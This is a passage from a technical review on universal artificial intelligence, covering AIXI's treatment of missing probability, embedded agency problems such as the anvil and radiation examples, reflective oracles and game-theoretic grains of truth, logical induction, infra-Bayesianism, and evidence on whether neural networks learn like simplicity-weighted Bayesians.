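so greed now beats caution. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would pay nothing and the two readings would agree on 2/3.

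Subtracting 2 from every reward shows another difference. The weights add up to 1, so this should lower every total by 2 and not change the agent's choice.

| Policy | Death | Ignorance | Death, rewards lowered by 2 | Ignorance, rewards lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Greedy | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 | −2/3 |

Under the death interpretation, the agent switches to greed because death still counts as 0, which is now the highest total available. Earlier work had found that agents whose rewards are all negative become suicidal for this reason. Under the ignorance interpretation, the ranking stays the same.

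The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function and the probabilities from below, it can approximate the policy's value from below too. The death reading does not guarantee this for utility functions in general. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with an agent's death, but they also accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Solomonoff's rescaling, which they mention as a third possibility, would make the greedy policy worth 2 in the perilous environment, because it would remove the danger from the calculation.

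## An agent that is part of the world it predicts, from 2012

AIXI's environment can send it a false reward, or stop sending rewards, but it cannot change how AIXI calculates which action to take. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen, presses buttons and can imagine every possible game in full, and nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A robot, by contrast, is physically part of the world it acts on, and they call such an agent embedded.

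### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's mixture contains only environments that a program can compute or approximate from below. AIXI is harder to compute than any of them, so a world containing a machine that runs AIXI would not be in the mixture. The convergence theorem requires the true environment to have positive weight, so it does not apply to that world.

AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, has the same problem. It runs each of its programs for at most t steps per cycle. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, points out that the agent itself takes more than t steps per cycle, so computing any world that contains it also takes more than t steps. AIXItl therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising t does not help, because the agent's own running time also increases.

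In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed the boundary between agent and environment. They first let the two share storage, so that each could modify the other, and then let the environment carry out all the agent's computations. They defined a measure of intelligence for such agents, but it requires a probability distribution over worlds. Soares objects that this distribution already has to contain our beliefs about the environment, which leaves open how an embedded agent should form such beliefs. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) list what is missing: the set of worlds that contain a given algorithm, a simplicity prior over that set, and a way to score the agent's predictions.

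### The anvil

Yudkowsky concluded from the boundary between agent and environment that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because it cannot represent the possibility that an outside event might change its own computation. The online entry *Anvil Problem* quotes him.

The word "will" is too strong, because AIXI explores only when it expects to gain reward by doing so, and it may stop exploring early. It also has hypotheses under which its inputs end after the anvil falls, since some programs stop producing output. But it lacks the reason people have for believing such a hypothesis, which is that they know brains do the thinking and anvils crush brains. In AIXI's mixture, "inputs stop when something breaks the grey box" is an extra rule that lengthens the program and lowers its weight. AIXI has also never seen its own inputs stop.

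*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) makes the fullest case that this is a serious fault. One reply there is that AIXI could learn about its own death by watching an anvil destroy its twin. A reader objects that this wouldn't work, because AIXI would treat the twin's destruction as just one more observation. Another reader imagines several AIXItl machines that can read each other's inputs. When an anvil turns one machine's inputs to garbage, the others might infer that the same would happen to them.

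Hutter has suggested a more practical remedy, which *The Problem with AIXI* also discusses. A person watches the agent and lowers its reward as it starts to lift the anvil, much as parents protect small children. This should work for dangers the trainers think of. But after learning that lifting anvils brings low rewards, AIXI would have no reason to extend the lesson to a strong magnet or a power cut.

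Damage can cause trouble even when it isn't fatal. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. Suppose a visit to such a room earns a reward of 1 if the robot acts as it intends and −10 if radiation changes its action, which happens one time in five. The expected reward of a visit is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. AIXI learns from its record that the right action earns 1 and the wrong one −10. Because it plans to take the right action, it values each visit at 1 and keeps going back in.

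Wyeth and Hutter describe a "hardened" version of the agent that recalculates in every cycle what it would have chosen at each earlier point. It can then treat any difference between those choices and what happened as a feature of the environment, and learn that the room is dangerous.

### What an embedded agent has to do

An embedded agent has to model itself and other agents as capable as it is, using far less computation than the world around it contains. Wyeth argues that one can study both kinds of modeling without also studying the limit on computation. A machine with unlimited computing power could still suffer radiation damage or meet an opponent that was trying to predict it. Wyeth admits that this approach risks producing a "theory of nothing", because every agent inside a world with limited computation has limits too.

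Self-knowledge can harm an agent even in a trivial choice. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that wants only money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If it knows that it will take the $10, taking the $5 has probability zero. The expected utility of taking the $5 is conditional on that event, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Replacing probabilities with proofs makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider the sentence "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0". If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition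 is false. So a proof of the sentence would make it true. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever one can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, one can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

AIXI avoids the trap only because its hypotheses never predict its actions. It considers each action in turn as an input from outside, an assumption that an embedded agent has to give up.

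### Two agents that predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes two programs that play this game with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other's code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. No other method of prediction would work either, because if the first program were certain to play heads, the second would foresee it and play tails, and the first would foresee that and play tails too.

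For Bayesian agents, this becomes the grain-of-truth problem. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each starting with a prior over the others' strategies and always choosing the best response to its beliefs. If each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

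The condition is hard to meet because the players are themselves Bayesians. Suppose Ann's prior covers every computable strategy. Her best response to that mixture is not computable, for much the same reason that Solomonoff's predictor is not, so the prior does not cover her own strategy. If Ben has the same prior, each player gives zero probability to the other's actual strategy.

A small class of strategies can contain the best response to any prior over that class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. If "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last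 move, is added, the best response is no longer always in the class. A player who has provoked a defection might now gain by cooperating again, which none of the strategies that defect for ever does.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues give every program access to the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary computer can. Each question is whether a given program returns 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The program in the question may consult the oracle too, which is why the oracle is called reflective.

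The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would never return 1, and if it always answered "no", the program would always return 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

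An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 1 and 0 without simulating anyone. If their expected utilities U(1) and U(0) lie between 0 and 1, it writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. The answer is "yes" if action 1 is better and "no" if action 0 is.

In matching pennies, let p be the probability that the first player chooses heads and q the probability that the second does. Heads is worth q to the first player and tails 1 − q, so the formula gives q. For the second player it gives 1 − p. If q were greater than 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so p would be 1. The formula would then give 0 for the second player, who would always choose tails, contradicting the assumption. A q below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so q must be 1/2, and p must be too. This is the game's only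 Nash equilibrium. The oracle provides the randomness, so neither player needs a rule about randomising.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, and that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it. It is therefore a strong assumption that the agents share an oracle, because in a game with several equilibria, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, the shared oracle determines which one they play.

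Leike and colleagues showed that one such oracle is limit computable, as Solomonoff's predictions are. The program that approximates it takes the first k questions and considers only answers whose probabilities are multiples of 2^−k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and discards any set of answers that these runs contradict. It then repeats this with k + 1 questions and a finer grid, and backtracks whenever no remaining set of answers extends the current one. Some set of answers survives at every stage, because rounding a reflective oracle's answers produces a set that is never discarded.

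With this oracle, they built a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to suitable priors over the class. Even with a grain of truth in its prior, a Bayesian agent may be too cautious to explore, and so fail to learn to act well in an unknown game. If the agents instead use Thompson sampling, then in any computable game, even one whose rules they do not know at the start, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response approaches 1.

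That left Kalai and Lehrer's original question, about ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor, answers it. They construct a mixture strategy that belongs to the class and gives weight to every strategy in it, so each player can use it as a model of an unknown opponent. In a computable game that repeats forever, players with this prior eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The paper also extends the oracle to games with more than two actions.

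The result is surprising for matching pennies, because a Bayesian has no reason to randomise unless both actions have exactly the same expected utility. In 2001 the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact to prove an impossibility result. When a tiny random amount is added to each payoff, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players choose definite actions. They then either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. In their setting the oracle also determines how to fill in the probability lost by programs that stall, and this can make the expected utilities of the two actions exactly equal. The reply is correct, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming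 that all players use the same oracle, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Joint AIXI and the copied bit

Applying Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and percepts puts an agent inside its own model more directly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result Joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that print actions and percepts in one sequence, so the agent treats its own actions as evidence about which world it is in. Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

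Wyeth and Hutter test Joint AIXI in one of the simplest possible environments. The agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its percept, so a history might begin 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0. They show that for some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. The probability it gives to the copied bit drops below some fixed level under 1 infinitely often. AIXI's usual mixture takes the actions as given, so the copying rule keeps a fixed share of the weight and AIXI learns it whatever the actions are.

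The difference arises because the troublesome actions follow no computable rule. A program for the whole sequence would have to produce both the actions and the copies, so no such program exists. The true process is therefore not among Joint AIXI's hypotheses, even though the copying part is very simple.

Dividing the predictions at each step by their sum, as Solomonoff preferred, fixes this. The rescaled probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic computable environment where the interaction never ends, whatever actions an adversary picks. So the shortfall in the copying example comes from missing probability, not from belief in the wrong bit. For example, if Joint AIXI gave 0.6 to the right bit and 0.001 to the wrong one, rescaling would give the right bit 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this works in random environments, but the question is open.

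The negative result is also limited because it covers action sequences chosen by an adversary, and nobody knows whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

A reflective oracle removes this difficulty, because the agent's own actions then come from a process inside its hypothesis class. Wyeth combines the two ideas in an agent that plans one step ahead and predicts its later actions instead of assuming it will control them, so it can learn that radiation changes what it does. But, like Self-AIXI with the untried lever, it may pass up a good plan because it does not trust itself to follow through. For example, such an agent might never leave its island, even if it swam well, because it could not rule out choosing to sink once it was in the water. An agent that planned its whole route would jump in at once, but it would also make the robot's mistake about the radioactive room.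 Wyeth offered a proof that enough self-trust makes the agent nearly optimal, but later marked the theorem as broken.

### Agents that resemble each other

Agents that converge to a Nash equilibrium can do badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, it is an equilibrium for both players to defect forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, develops a theory in which agents can do better by noticing that they are alike.

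Each hypothesis in this theory is a "universe", which covers the agent's own behaviour together with everything else. What the agent does can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. If both cooperate each gets 3, if both defect each gets 1, and if only one defects it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let s be the agent's probability that the copy will do whatever it does. Then

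cooperating: 3 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = 3s

defecting: 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7. A causal decision theorist would defect anyway, for the same reason they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours this kind of resemblance, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and "the other player is the same" takes 10 more. A universe with the copy then has 2^990 times the weight of a universe with any particular unrelated 1,000-bit agent. But there are about 2^1000 such alternatives, and together they may outweigh the copy by about a thousand to one, so the agent would still need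 evidence before it assumed that another agent was a copy of itself.

The main theorem concerns a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of other agents. If the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, their predictions converge to the truth and their play approaches such an equilibrium. The first half of the theory assumes this condition, called a grain of truth, and the second half uses reflective oracles to construct a prior that satisfies it and covers all computable universes.

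The equilibrium is subjective because the agents' predictions become accurate for what they actually do, but an agent that always defects may hold false beliefs about what would happen if it cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents, but the convergence theorem does not show that agents reach it. Under the theory, cooperation between similar agents is possible, and rational for those who accept evidential reasoning, but not inevitable.

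### Too little computation, and no true hypothesis

All these agents have unlimited computing power, so computation never has a downside for them. In Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes and can get one by asking. It could get all ten by cracking a code, but this takes so much computation that the agent's hardware heats up, and the box destroys the prizes when its thermometer detects the heat. The outcome therefore depends on both the agent's decision and how the agent reached it. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn from experience that some of them make it hot. That seems right if the agent can recover from losing a few prizes while it learns.

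An agent with limited computing power must also be unsure about some facts that follow from what it knows. For example, a ticket might pay 1 if the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory requires a price of 0 or 1, since logic determines the digit, but 0.10 is the sensible price for anyone who cannot compute it.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the work on embedded agents began, proposed logical induction as a theory of such prices. A bookmaker who could calculate the digit would profit from a price of 0.10, so logical induction relaxes the Dutch book argument by considering only traders whose strategies a computer can run reasonably quickly. No such trader should be able to make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the price stayed at 0.20 for a long series of similar digits, a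 trader could do this by selling every ticket, so the prices have to approach 0.10 unless some quick method finds a pattern.

Their algorithm achieves this by simulating more and more traders and, at each step, finding prices at which the traders' combined trades cannot gain much. Its prices for provable statements approach 1, often long before a proof appears. But Wyeth notes that the best proposals of this kind need exponential time to beat every fast rule of thumb. The five-and-ten example also shows that an agent needs more than a theory of belief, such as logical induction, to choose well.

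Infra-Bayesianism deals with a different consequence of the agent being smaller than its world, which is that every complete hypothesis it can hold may be false. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that she and her co-author Alex Appel developed it for this situation. Its hypotheses can be incomplete, such as "every second bit is a 0", which leaves the other bits open. Mathematically, such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent takes the action with the highest worst-case expected utility over that set.

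Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. Action b gives the same reward with a probability that depends on something far too complicated to model, but that always lies between 0.4 and 0.9. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and chooses a. If the hypothesis is correct about these probabilities, the agent will average at least 0.6, however complicated the rest of the world is. But it chooses a even if b's probability would usually have been 0.9, and the guarantee is very weak when the hypothesis leaves most things open.

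*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the theory to agents without a fixed boundary. The agent's hypotheses are about which computations the universe is running, and it locates itself by finding its own program among them. This has the hard-to-accept consequence that the agent can never prefer that a computation not run, even one that is a mind in pain.

Wyeth now considers infra-Bayesianism the more promising of the two approaches to limited computation, because its researchers look for algorithms with provable guarantees. But a far more capable machine might have found better algorithms than its designers did, and their theory would then not describe it.

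## Do trained neural networks learn like simplicity-weighted Bayesians? Evidence from 2018 to 2026

The neural networks behind current AI systems are long formulas with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes a little at a time to reduce errors on examples. A network contains no list of hypotheses or table of priors, but it could still resemble the idealised learner in two independent ways. First, training might favour simple functions over complicated ones that fit the examples equally well, as a simplicity-weighted prior does. Second, once training ends and the parameters are fixed, the network might use the text it is given as evidence and revise its predictions according to Bayes' rule. Researchers have found both in small networks, but large language models match Bayes' rule only in part.

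### The bias towards simple functions

Many parameter settings can make a network compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them make the neuron always output 0, and four make it always output 1. Eleven other functions, such as "both inputs are 1", have one setting each, and the remaining three functions of two inputs have none. A setting picked at random therefore has a 16 in 27 chance of giving a constant function.

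Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the same effect in a network with seven binary inputs and two inner layers of 40 neurons. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion random draws of the parameters would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and they tended to be ones whose tables of outputs compress well. The theory behind the study gives an upper limit on the probability of a function f:

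P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) − b)

Here a and b are constants, and in practice researchers estimate K with a compression program. A complicated function therefore can't be very probable, but a simple one may still be improbable. The theory shows what form any bias in a network takes, but doesn't prove that the network is biased.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Chris Mingard and colleagues tested whether training a network favors the same functions as drawing its parameters at random. For functions that fit a set of training examples, they compared the probability that training ends at a function with the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute it, given that those parameters fit the examples. The second probability is a Bayesian posterior whose prior comes from the random draw. The two agreed closely for several network designs and for both image and text data. Mingard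 and colleagues concluded that trained networks' bias toward certain functions comes mainly from the way parameters map to functions, and that the training method makes only a secondary difference.

Their later paper, *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions by changing the scale of the random starting weights. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so a weak bias would leave most of the probability on complicated ones. They found that networks do well on structured data when the bias is strong enough to cancel this growth. Solomonoff's prior weights of 2^−K also cancel it.

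"Simple" in these experiments mostly means that the table of outputs compresses well, which is different from having a short program. A program that reports whether the number of 1s in its input is odd is very short, yet networks are notoriously bad at learning this function from examples. Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, found a similar gap when they trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, with an objective that directly rewarded short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, a simple solution that generalised well scored best on this objective, but standard training methods starting from random parameters failed to find it.

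Other research examines the parameters. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* concerns networks whose weights can take only two values, so the algorithmic complexity of the weights can be estimated during training. A link between that estimate and the network's progress supports the idea that learning is a kind of compression. It is weaker evidence about which function the network computes, because different sets of weights can compute the same function.

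Together, the experiments make it likely that small networks have a bias toward simple functions. They don't show that this bias matches the one in Solomonoff's prior, and nobody can list the functions that a large language model might have learned.

### Why predicting many tasks gives Bayesian predictions

The case for Bayesian updating within a context starts from a short proof. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what came next. Suppose half the training sequences come from a device that always prints 1 and half from a fair coin. Then 1/2 + 1/16, or 18/32, of the sequences begin with 111, and 1/2 + 1/32, or 17/32, begin with 1111. So after 111, the next symbol is a 1 in 17 cases out of 18.

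If a network gives probability p to a 1 in this context, its average loss there is

−17/18 × log p − 1/18 × log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 17/18. An explicit Bayesian would get the same answer by a longer route. After 111, the posterior of the always-1 device is 8/9 and that of the coin is 1/9, so the chance of another 1 is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or 17/18. The network never has to calculate a posterior. It only has to match the frequencies in its training data, context by context, and for data from a mixture of sources those frequencies are the mixture's predictions.

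Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this argument and the evidence for it in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. The proof requires that the network can represent the mixture's predictions and that training finds the parameters that do so. The prior is how often each source appears in the training data. A network trained this way will favour simple explanations only if simple sources are common in that data, whatever biases its design adds.

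Trained networks can come very close to the exact Bayesian answer where one is available. In early work that Genewein and colleagues describe, networks trained on many coins of different bias matched the exact predictions for a new coin, and researchers could find the running counts of heads and tails in the networks' internal states. A harder test used a coin whose bias changed at unannounced moments. Over 256 tosses, the networks' total loss differed from that of the exact algorithm by only about 0.01 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and their predictions adapted quickly after a change. Networks trained on one pattern of changes did worse on a different pattern, as the exact algorithm does with the wrong prior, which suggests that they had learned the prior as well as the predictions.

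### Networks trained on random programs

If the training data determine the prior, one could in principle choose data that give a network Solomonoff's prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this by training networks on the outputs of random programs, which have the distribution M. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They proved that the trained network approaches Solomonoff's predictor as these limits and the amount of data grow, provided that the network can represent and learn it.

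Most random programs produce uninteresting output, so the team used a small language with seven instructions and sampled its programs in a way that raised the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137. The prior provably remains universal as long as every program can still be sampled, much as it does with Sterkenburg's biased coin.

They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences, and compared three sources of data:

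- On sequences that a short stretch of recent history predicts, context-tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer. The largest transformer matched it, and so did the largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.
- On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, larger networks did better and the largest transformer did best.
- On the random programs, every network beat a loose limit on the loss, which comes from the length of the program that printed the sequence. Their losses grew with the length of that program.

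Only the first of these is a direct comparison with a Bayesian. No one can compute Solomonoff's predictions for the random programs, and the loose limit counts only a single program, while the true mixture would add up all of them. A good approximation would beat this limit, but a much poorer predictor might too.

The networks trained on random programs showed some transfer to the other two sources. The transformers became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs gained most on the sequences with short histories. This is modest evidence that the networks had learned something general.

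The most telling failure came on sequences longer than the 256 symbols used in training. At 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed badly even on the source where they had matched the exact answer. The LSTMs got worse more gradually, while context-tree weighting works at any length. The transformers had evidently learned to imitate Bayesian predictions up to the training length without learning a procedure that also works beyond it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is how transformers represent positions in a sequence.

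### Language models on unfamiliar data

*LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, a one-week project, tested how OpenAI's GPT-2 models from 2019, which were trained on internet text, do with the output of random programs. It used 10,000 binary sequences from the random-program generator, written as 0s and 1s separated by commas. The GPT-2 models did far better than simple statistical models trained on other sequences from the same generator. A transformer trained specially for the task did best by a small margin, though it had only about a tenth of the training that Grau-Moya and colleagues gave theirs.

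Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently outperform smaller ones, though they did slightly better on long sequences. If larger text predictors approximated Solomonoff's predictor more closely, we would expect a clearer trend. The larger models may have been more strongly biased toward ordinary text, so that it took longer sequences to overcome the bias.

Compression gives better evidence at larger scale, because a model that predicts data better can compress them further. Genewein and colleagues report results for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained only on text. The table shows the compressed size of a gigabyte of each kind of data as a percentage of its original size, so lower is better.

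| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general compressor | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG, made for images | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on text | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The small transformer more than doubles the size of images and speech because it assigns very low probability to data that doesn't look like text. Chinchilla, which was not trained on images or speech, compresses both better than the specialised compressors. It must be picking up patterns in each file as it processes the data, as one would hope a predictor with a broad prior would.

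These figures exclude the size of the compressor. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so storing the model along with a gigabyte of text needs about 140 times the space of the text alone. Solomonoff's measure includes this length, so by that measure the model is a very poor explanation of one gigabyte. It would score better on a much larger dataset, because its parameters count only once. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for a compromise between model size and compression by training small transformers on 165 gigabytes of data. Models with up to 20 million parameters could beat standard compressors even with their own size included, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. Either the ability to adapt to new kinds of data appears somewhere between that size and a billion parameters, or it depends on the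 training data. Nobody has yet located the threshold.

### Testing language models for Bayesian updating

Suppose a learner watches a coin of unknown bias, and at the start considers every bias equally likely. After two 1s and a 0, it gives another 1 a probability of 3/5. If it then sees a 1 it will move to 4/6, and if it sees a 0 it will move to 3/6. The average of these, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is, is

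3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5

A Bayesian learner that considers the order of the tosses irrelevant can't expect its prediction to drift up or down. This is the martingale property. A model violates it if it gives a probability of 0.6 for a 1 now, but would give 0.8 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0, because its next prediction would average 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested language models for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective* (2024) and found systematic violations. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, concludes that real language models pass such tests only partially. It adds that reordering the examples in a prompt changes the models' predictions, which should not happen if the order carries no information.

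Any model that predicts the next symbol also gives a probability to every complete sequence, and its later predictions follow from that distribution by conditioning. Every language model could therefore be called a Bayesian with a single hypothesis, much as Shah's construction makes every policy a utility maximiser. Calling a model Bayesian has content only if the hypotheses are specified. The failure in the example shows that the model can't be treating the tosses as those of one coin with a fixed bias, because it gives the next toss a 0.6 chance of being a 1 and the toss after that 0.68.

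Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, and that the violations measure how far real models are from that point. Their reply defends the theorem, but it also means that no one can predict from the theorem alone how a particular language model will update.

Linlu Qiu and colleagues found a larger shortfall, and a way to reduce it, in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In each of several rounds, a simulated traveller chose among three flights, and an assistant had to infer the traveller's preferences and recommend a flight. An exact Bayesian assistant improved from round to round, while ordinary language models improved little after the first. Qiu and colleagues then trained models to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the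 wrong early ones. These models did better than models trained on the correct choices. Even a wrong early recommendation contains information about what was reasonable to believe at the time, which the correct choices lack. The skill also carried over to hotels and online shopping.

Language models can learn to update more like a Bayesian, but their usual training hadn't taught them to do it reliably in these studies. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and those of late 2026 may come closer to Bayesian updating.

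### The learning coefficient

The work on simple functions measures simplicity by counting parameter settings, while Solomonoff's prior measures it by program length. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the parameter-counting measure precise, and in 2026 Will Troiani and Daniel Murfet connected it to program length.

Suppose two models each have two parameters, x and y, between −1 and 1. The first model's error is x² + y², so it fits well only if both parameters are close to zero. The second model's error is (x × y)², so it fits well if either is. The share of settings with an error below 0.0001 is about 0.008% in the first model and 5.6% in the second. As the permitted error ε shrinks, this share falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is 1 for the first model and 1/2 for the second. In ordinary statistical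 models λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much smaller, because many settings give the same function.

A Bayesian who uses such a model gives the data a probability Z, the average over all parameter settings of the probability each gives to the data. For n independent data points, Watanabe's formula is

−log Z = n × L + λ × log n − (m − 1) × log log n + a bounded term

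where L is the average loss at the best setting and m is a whole number that counts a finer feature of the geometry. It is 1 for the first model above and 2 for the second. With a million data points, and ignoring the bounded term, the first model needs about 20 bits more than n × L and the second about 6. A smaller learning coefficient therefore means a shorter description of the same data.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) shows that Solomonoff's prior contains this calculation. The paper constructs one program that chooses a parameter setting in stages while it prints data. In the paper's two-parameter example, the program uses the centre of the whole square for the first data point, the centre of a randomly chosen quarter for the second, and the centre of one of 64 smaller squares for the third. The squares shrink fast enough to keep the error in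 the log-probability of data point t below 1/t². The errors sum to at most π²/6 however long the data are, so the probability the program assigns to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of Z.

The program is one of those in Solomonoff's sum, so M is at least a fixed fraction of Z. The description length −log M is then at most the right-hand side of Watanabe's formula plus a constant for the length of the model's description. If a network with a small learning coefficient fits the data well, Solomonoff's prior must also give the data a high probability.

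The implication holds in only one direction, since data with a very short program may have no network that fits them with a small learning coefficient, as the odd-number function suggests. The theorem assumes independent data and a model that never gives any outcome a probability near zero. It concerns an exact Bayesian average over parameters, so it doesn't show that training finds the parameters this average favours.

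### Small average errors and rare tasks

Every trained network is at best an approximation of the Bayesian mixture, and the approximation may be much worse on some tasks than on others. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out by how much. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's expected loss on a whole sequence exceeds the mixture's, and let w be the share of the training data that comes from a particular task. An exact mixture's total squared error on that task is at most ln(1/w). For the network, the limit is about

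1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w)

Suppose η is only 0.01 bits and the task makes up a millionth of the training data. The exact mixture's error is then at most about 14, while the upper bound on the network's error is about 11,000. But the approximation adds at most 0.007 to the average error over all tasks.

A network can predict well on average under the mixture and still fail on a rare task. Suppose the opening of a sequence has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, and the network's next 10,000 predictions along that sequence are replaced with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but only in one sequence in a million, so the expected total loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On the rare task itself, the opening always occurs, and each coin toss has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 5,000. A benchmark that averaged over common tasks would not detect these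 errors.

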